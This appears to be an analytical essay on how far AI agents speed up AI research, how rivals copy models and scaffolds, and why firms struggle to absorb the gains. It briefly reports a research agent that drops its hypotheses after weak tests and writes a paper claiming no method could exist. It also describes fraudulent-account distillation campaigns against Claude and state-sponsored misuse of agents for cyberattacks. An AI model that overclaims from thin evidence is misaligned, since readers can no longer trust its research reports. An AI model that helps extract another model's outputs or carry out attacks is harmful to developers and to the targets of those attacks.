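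The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent had to design a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. It ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist.

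Both agents used AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human experts later criticised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent made many of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

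Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected its design. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and AI companies have released better ones since. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between engineering and research judgement in mid-2026, but weak evidence about how long the gap will last.

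AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one at an academic workshop in 2025. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 such papers has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

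### The low-hanging improvements

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents can make quick progress and then slow down. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, H and A the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a the rates at which they find improvements. The share still on the tree is

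λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

Spending on agents, A, appears only in the first term, so no amount of it gets the apples on the higher branches. Suppose 40 percent of the improvements are within reach, and a dollar spent on agents finds them ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. With h = 0.1 and a = 1 for each $1,000, the shares found are:

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
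| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is just over $5,000. But a developer should switch to people after spending about $1,800 on agents, because beyond that point the next dollar buys more improvements when spent on human work. People then make the same percentage progress per dollar as before, so the agents have provided a level effect. A rival that later runs similar agents on its own code can get much the same gain.

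The model also explains how agents can achieve a 52-fold gain on one task and 1.5 percent on another. Code that nobody has optimised has many easy improvements left, but contributors to NanoGPT had already made most of the easy ones. Running the same agent twice does not double the gain, because the first run leaves fewer easy improvements for the second.

The fit is not exact. METR's newer agents kept making roughly equal gains each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars, without reaching a clear limit. Human discoveries may also create new easy improvements for agents, which the model leaves out. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what agents could do in March 2026 also vary, from about a week of professional work in one passage to around a month in another.

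A better model can reach higher branches, so each generation may bring another jump. In Cunningham and Shetty's version with successive generations, self-sustaining progress requires the newly reachable apples to raise the next model's reach by more than the last increase, a condition that resembles Burtsev's. That can continue only while the higher branches have enough apples.

### Whether the gains reach the next model

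An improvement on a fixed test helps build a better model only if it also works in that model's training. People invented Muon, a method of updating a model during training, for the NanoGPT contest, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models.

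Even if Claude's 1.5 percent gain carried over fully, it would equal only about five days of progress at the usual rate, at which algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A developer could collect many such gains from different parts of its software, though a large gain in one part may matter little overall. For example, Cunningham and Shetty report that Google's AlphaEvolve agent made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster. If that code took up 5 percent of the training time, total training time would fall by just under 1 percent.

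Agents should find it easier to improve the later stages of training than the first phase, because tests of the later stages need few resources, while a change to the first phase that works on a small model may fail on a large one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This is more direct evidence of AI helping to build AI, but Luna was not a more capable successor to Sol. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI left the episode out of its 81-page system card.

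### An experiment that would settle more

Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure the productivity gains from more capable AI. A developer could randomly assign research teams to use either its newest model or an older one for several months. Every team would have the same number of staff and the same computing budget. Few people would refuse to take part, because every team would have AI. Experts who did not know which model a team had used would then judge its research. Each result would need several judges, because the NeurIPS committees disagreed so often.

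The two models would have to be far apart on the ECI. Suppose the natural logarithm of teams' output has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a team one standard deviation above average produces about 65 percent more. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would need about 1,400 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 15 percent gain per point from a 9 percent gain. If they were four points apart, it would need about 85 teams in each group.

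The developer could also let half the teams in each group run agents unattended and have the other half approve each step. Comparing teams that use the same model would measure the autonomy premium in research, which none of the experiments above isolated.

Judges would still have to guess which results would help a larger model. To check, the developer could train two new models with equal computing power, one with each group's improvements, and give both the same research problems. Only the largest developers have enough teams and machines for such a trial, and a developer that kept its best model from half its researchers for months could fall behind its rivals.

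## Copying: agent software, model outputs and who keeps the returns

Even if agents speed up a developer's research, rivals can catch up by copying the results, and some parts of an agent are much easier to copy than others. The scaffold is the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. A rival can often work out the scaffold's design by using the product. It can also imitate the model's behaviour by training its own model on the original's answers. To get the model itself, a rival would need the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and would have to steal them unless the developer published them. A rival also has to get computing capacity from a supplier. Know-how, such as a sense of which jobs an agent will get wrong, spreads mainly when people change employers.

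The permissive software firm lets agents release routine changes without approval, and that rule is the easiest thing to copy. The cautious firm could adopt it tomorrow, but would need much longer to build the automated tests that catch bad changes overnight. Without those tests, the rule might do the firm more harm than good.

### Why inventors often lose the returns

The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. The economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, explains why innovators so often lose their markets.

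To earn money from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. If rivals can easily imitate the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets that are hard to obtain. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately, so it gained no significant advantage from either. Patents often fail to prevent imitation, because rivals can find another way to do the same thing at modest cost.

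An inventor can hire a general-purpose asset, such as a factory that makes running shoes, on ordinary terms, but must build a specialised asset or depend on its owner. Computing capacity is somewhere in between. The same chips can run any company's models, but while chips are scarce, their owners can demand a large share of the profit. In July 2026, demand for Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was so high that within days the company stopped registering new users for lack of computing capacity, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

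### How much the scaffold is worth

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. A team at Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build an open version. Its agent scored 55 percent on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, compared with 67 percent for OpenAI's. Some of the difference probably came from the model, which OpenAI had trained for this kind of work. The software around the model also mattered. When the team made its agent write its actions in a standard data format instead of as code, the score fell to 33 percent with the same model.

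Elaborate scaffolds seem to have become less valuable as models have improved. In 2024, researchers at Princeton found that GPT-4 fixed 18 percent of a set of real software bugs with SWE-agent, a scaffold they had designed for the purpose, and 11 percent with an ordinary command line. A year later, the same group released a scaffold of only about 100 lines. With it, GPT-4o solved 22 percent of the tasks on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. OpenAI reported about 75 percent for GPT-5 with its own set-up.

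Changing the model therefore added 43 points, while changing the scaffold and settings added about ten. The tasks come from public projects, so newer models' training data may include some of the answers, which would exaggerate the model's contribution. But METR's work also suggests that the scaffold plays a small role. In February 2026, it found no clear evidence that Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex let the same models complete longer tasks than METR's own simpler scaffolds did.

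Companies also publish their own scaffolds. Google released the code of its Gemini CLI coding agent in June 2025, and within a month Alibaba had adapted it into Qwen Code for its own models. In March 2026, a packaging mistake at Anthropic exposed about half a million lines of Claude Code's source. Anthropic's revenue kept growing rapidly in the following months, so customers probably weren't staying because the code was secret.

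Criminals and spies also benefit from easy copying. In 2025, Anthropic found a suspected state-sponsored group using agents to carry out cyberattacks. By September 2026, freely available software reproduced much of that group's scaffold, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

### How far open models lag

A scaffold is of little use without a good model, so a follower's position depends mostly on how soon it can get one. For a follower that cannot train its own, the lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shows how long this takes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the lag for several kinds of work.

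| Source | Ability | Period or model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General (ECI) | 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
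| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The rise in the lag from three months to four may not be real. A month of progress adds only about 1.2 ECI points, and the score of the best open model in Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6, has a confidence interval almost 11 points wide. The two cyber estimates for 2026 also come from different tests, so they do not show that the lag has grown since AISI measured it.

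The gap looks larger when measured in points. Since January, open models have been an average of 8 points behind, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The difference is probably partly because a lag in months compares an open model with the first closed model that was equally good, and the best closed models have improved by the time the open model appears. For example, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

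The gap in points is hard to track over time because Epoch AI has revised its scores. In October 2025, it put the average gap at 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 scores, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

Open models seem further behind when they must work alone for a long time. In AISI's tests of individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best even when new. AISI considers these results weaker because they come from fewer tests, and it did not tune its software to get the most out of the open models.

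### When the same delay means a bigger gap

A follower that stays exactly four months behind can still fall further behind in capability if the leader speeds up, because the capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of progress. A four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 ECI points if the leader gains 14 points a year, and 9.3 if it gains 28.

The same is true of the length of task an agent can complete. If that length doubles every eight months, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every four months, the leader's tasks are twice as long. When progress accelerates, the gap grows in proportion to the rate of progress. In the gap equation, this looks like positive net feedback, even though the follower stays four months behind.

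A constant lag is therefore only partly reassuring. Others will soon have access to whatever the leader can do today, which is enough for a customer whose work does not get harder. But a company competing against the leader's newest agents faces a larger disadvantage each year.

### Copying a model through its answers

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they can also use it on a rival's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

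The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and the reasoning behind an agent's actions, the skills that let a model work with little supervision. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Buying a model's answers costs far less than the research that went into the model. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and a million tokens cost $25, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000, though the copier would also have to pay for training. A model that only imitates another's answers will usually remain somewhat worse. But Anthropic says that copiers also use Claude to write practice tasks and grade answers, and a model that learns from its own successes on such tasks could eventually surpass Claude at them.

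Other accusations followed. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain the outputs of American models. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk. The agencies claimed that distillation is "the core" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports.

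The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that one model was distilled from another. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But K3 could also have learned the name from text Claude wrote that was on the public internet. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

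The Chinese government also rejected the accusation, and Moonshot had not commented on it when The News International published *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. OpenAI identified related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, and that nobody has independently published server logs or training data that would settle the matter.

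K3's weaknesses provide some indirect evidence of distillation. On a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent with their safeguards switched off. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while they did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason: Claude normally refuses to help with advanced attacks, so a distiller would have few such answers to learn from. This fits the accusation, but Moonshot may also have cared less about hacking than about coding. Distillation seems plausible, but the number of months it saved is much harder to estimate.

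### Who gets the money

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding agent, and the application firm that sells it passes $70 on to a model developer. If the developer spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in early 2026, $38.50 of that would go to cloud companies and, through them, to chipmakers. The application firm would have $30 left and the developer $31.50, before paying staff and other costs.

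Profits have so far gone mainly to the owners of scarce assets, as Teece's theory would predict. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has kept more than half of its revenue as operating profit in recent years. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Those losses include heavy spending on research, which may pay off later, so selling access to models may itself be profitable.

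Copying limits how long a developer can charge a high price for any one level of ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and did about as well overall in AISI's tests of individual hacking skills. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. The saving is smaller for work that the cheaper model does less reliably, because the customer also pays for failed attempts and for someone to notice them.

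Customers therefore receive much of the benefit. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and that stronger competition is good for buyers. The leader can still earn a premium on its newest model, but it has to keep replacing that model to keep the premium.

Consumer surplus is the value customers get from a product beyond the price they pay. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) estimate it at about $172 billion a year for generative AI in the United States. For comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion late in 2026, including revenue from business customers and the rest of the world. Such surplus estimates depend on how much money people would want in return for giving up a service, which they may find hard to judge.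 The $172 billion figure also covers all uses of generative AI, most of which involve little autonomy.

Firms that build products on other companies' models are in a weaker position. Cursor, for example, had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue but relied on models from developers that also sold coding agents. Tunguz, an investor, argues that a company needs computing capacity, models and distribution to win in this market. Cursor had distribution, and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, had computing capacity. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. The two companies had been training a model together before the purchase, according to Fortune (2026).

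On 28 August, soon after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor, proposing 12 November as the cutoff date, and would not give it future models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The decision also removes OpenAI's models from a product that competes with Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says access to models has become a competitive tool. Developers can still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models through their own accounts.

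Teece found a similar dependence in petrochemicals. A company that licenses a chemical process also needs the licensor's catalyst, and the licensor can cut off the supply if the company breaks the contract. An application firm can protect itself by using several models or training its own. Good open models make both easier, so they help the firm keep more of the $100.

### What slows copying

A model's reasoning before it answers is especially useful for training a copy, but developers can hide it. By October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. It was often banning accounts within two hours of a distillation campaign starting. But unnamed sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was less well protected. If this is true, a follower's progress depends on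 the least protected of the leading models, and one developer's defences do little to slow it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun sharing information about such campaigns in April.

An agent's actions are also harder to hide than a chatbot's reasoning. When an agent edits files or runs commands on a customer's computer, the customer can record each step, and those records can serve as training data.

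Kratsios argued in April that models built through distillation may not hold up as developers get better at preventing it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that relied on copying might then lack the know-how to continue alone. But the companies accused of distillation also do their own research and keep the models and skills they already have.

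Keeping a model private gives stronger protection. If a developer uses a new model only internally for three months, rivals cannot collect its answers during that time. If they then match it four months after its release, they are seven months behind the developer. But the developer loses three months of sales, which could have paid for more computing capacity. Limiting a release to trusted customers is a compromise, because it brings in some revenue while giving distillers fewer ways to access the model.

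Security matters most for the weights, because stealing them would give a thief the model itself in a day, while distillation takes months and produces only an approximation. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have to steal again to keep up with newer versions. Know-how can also leak. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

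Data from private use may be the hardest to copy, because competitors never see it. A company that has run agents for a year has records of which tasks failed, what its staff corrected and which checks caught the mistakes. Jayson Lynch, one of the "meek models" researchers, told Murray that companies that use their own high-quality data will be better placed than those that keep building bigger models. A company's records are most useful for its own kind of work, so they are more likely to protect a lead in one industry than a lead in AI as a whole.

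## Field studies of adopting organisations: limits on absorbing the gains

Even an agent that rivals cannot copy is worth little to a firm if its output waits in a queue for someone to check it. Suppose agents take over a share p of the work in a project and do it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If agents do half the work on a project ten times as fast, the project runs 1.8 times as fast. If they do that half instantly, it still runs only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

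Making agents faster therefore gives a leader very little advantage. If agents do half the work at both of two firms, a leader with instant agents is only 10 percent ahead of a rival whose agents work ten times as fast as people. Increasing autonomy helps more because it raises p, the share of work that agents do. A leader whose agents did 60 percent of the work at tenfold speed would be 20 percent ahead of the same rival.

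Each human step a firm removes also speeds up the project more than the last one did. Raising the agents' share of the work from 90 to 100 percent increases the project's speed from 5.3 to ten times the original. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt large leads while people still do much of the work, but they become a poor one as people's share approaches zero.

### Where the queue moves

When work arrives continuously, the slowest stage sets the pace. Suppose the permissive software firm can handle these numbers of changes a week:

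| Stage | Before agents | Agents write the code | Software also reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Review | 25 | 25 | 250 |
| Testing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Customers trying the changes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Finished changes | 20 | 25 | 40 |

Writing ten times as much code raises output by only 25 percent, because review becomes the limit. Automating review makes testing the limit, and faster testing would make customers the limit. If the software controlled lifts, engineers would also have to test it in real lifts, and faster coding would not speed up those tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) found in a theoretical model that productivity is especially sensitive to thinly staffed tasks, so hiring a second tester may help a firm more than buying a better coding agent.

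Real stages are not quite this rigid, since a developer with more code to choose from can sometimes release a little more without extra review. Demirer and colleagues estimated how much of a gain survives each stage, using data on autocomplete. If the input to a stage grows by a factor of A and the human effort there stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

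Even with unlimited input, this factor cannot exceed 1.59. Five such stages separate a line of code from a software release, so tripling the amount of code would raise releases by 9 percent, and an unlimited amount would add less than half a percentage point more. Agents that work at later stages can increase releases more. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging it into the main code. Only two stages separate it from a release, so an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise releases by 32 percent.

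The formula probably overstates the bottleneck, because it doesn't account for people shifting their time between tasks. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025.

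AI may not have caused the whole increase. After removing changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised a typical developer's output 1.46-fold. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the researchers could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

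He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was close to ideal for coding agents. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was new. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain was also expensive, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

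The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company responded mainly by sending more work to automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
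| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent. The total also tripled, so about nine times as many pull requests went without human review.

Careful human review did not get faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the company eased because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

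At the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge after their first human review than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents in that study may have received simpler tasks, so the faster merging is weak evidence that reviewers find AI-written code easier to check.

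### What happens when people stop reviewing

Removing human review clears the queue of changes waiting for approval but lets more errors through. Suppose that reviewing a change costs $50 of an engineer's time and prevents a serious fault in one change out of 100. Skipping the review saves money if a serious fault costs less than $5,000 on average. That may be true for the wording on a help page, but probably not for the code that charges customers' cards. A firm can therefore gain by choosing which changes people must review, instead of reviewing everything or nothing.

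The average harm from an error is a poor guide when one error can close the business. Cruise lost its driverless permits after a single crash, and years of time saved would not have made up for losing them.

He and his colleagues found no sudden fall in quality at their company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They were apparently busier in general, rather than spending an unusually large share of their time on repairs.

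Other figures from the company are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests, which implies that bug fixes rose from about 14 to 20 percent of pull requests. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired old faults, and AI also writes clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count. The share of changes that were reversed fell, but the number of reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, and customers are affected by the total number of faults.

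None of these measures captures outages or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Such code may be one reason why output later fell in the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

People may also read less carefully when they do review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no sign of AI. This suggests they were paying less attention, although more verbose code would also lower the rate. Reviewers were also a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to look at AI-written changes at all. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

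### From code to users

Demirer and colleagues found that a 180 percent rise in coding activity came with only 30 percent more releases. The gain shrank at each stage, most clearly for interactive agents, which raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether the public was using more new software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline. But each month's releases together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier months' releases had. They measured use by downloads on Android and Chrome, and by the number of ratings on Apple's store.

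A larger share of new apps also failed to find users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The share that reached ten ratings fell by a third, so developers would have to release 50 percent more apps to keep the number reaching ten ratings the same. The data do not show whether the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them.

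App store data also leave out the software that companies write for themselves. In a McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the same functions with coding agents. Such a decision can save a company money without adding to app store downloads.

### Profits and adoption

If those savings were large and common, they should appear in profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the McKinsey survey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22 percent.

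Thirty-seven percent of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. This could hide some progress, because the share would not change if companies that already made a small profit from AI began to make more. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit, and called its impact significant, also stayed at about 6 percent. Meanwhile, 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. All these answers are opinions, and few respondents could have known what their company would have earned without AI.

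Official figures show much lower adoption, because they include many small businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, according to a National Academies document. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates for the period ending 3 May of 19.8 percent nationally, 39.7 percent in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail.

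*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. More than half of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. The Census Bureau counts any use of AI, so we can infer little about autonomy from its figures. But in both surveys, use was growing mainly among larger organisations, which would be the first to pull ahead if the gains arrived later.

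### The productivity J-curve

Gains might well arrive later if firms have to reorganise first, as in Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's productivity J-curve. Accounts record the output lost while they reorganise but not the value of the new processes, so measured productivity falls before it rises.

Suppose two firms each produce 100 units a year. One spends two years reorganising, during which it produces 90 units a year, and then produces 120. Its rival does the same two years later:

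| Output per year | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 and 4 | From year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Later adopter | 100 | 90 | 120 |

The early adopter has a lead, but at first it is hidden because the firm looks 10 percent worse. It is a third ahead in years 3 and 4, and then the lead disappears. By then it has produced 40 more units in total, which could pay for another round of improvements. The lead would compound only if each round helped the firm start the next one further ahead. A rival that learned from the early adopter's mistakes could finish its own reorganisation sooner.

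McElheran and colleagues found early losses and later growth among American manufacturers, which fits the curve, but they studied industrial AI from before coding agents existed.

He and colleagues compare their results to the early decades of business computing, when firms benefited from the technology only after they had reorganised. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 12 percent at first, and output had roughly doubled after nine months. Output never dipped, as it would in a full J-curve, so the pattern is a delayed gain. The models also improved during those months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of developers' experience. When they tested for a jump in output after each major model release, they found just as large a jump at an invented release date in August 2025 as at the real ones.

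Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth in developers' output gains to better models. They looked at developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The gain in these developers' output fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, which kept the same underlying model, showed no later rise. If better models explain most of the growth, a firm that starts late gets the improvement on its first day, and early adopters have little hidden lead.

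This is good evidence about individual developers but weaker evidence about whole companies, which also have to rebuild their testing, review and approval rules. A better test would compare firms that adopted agents at different times but now use the same model. Rebuilding may not take long, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months of the order to double output, so a rival that moved as quickly might be less than a year behind.
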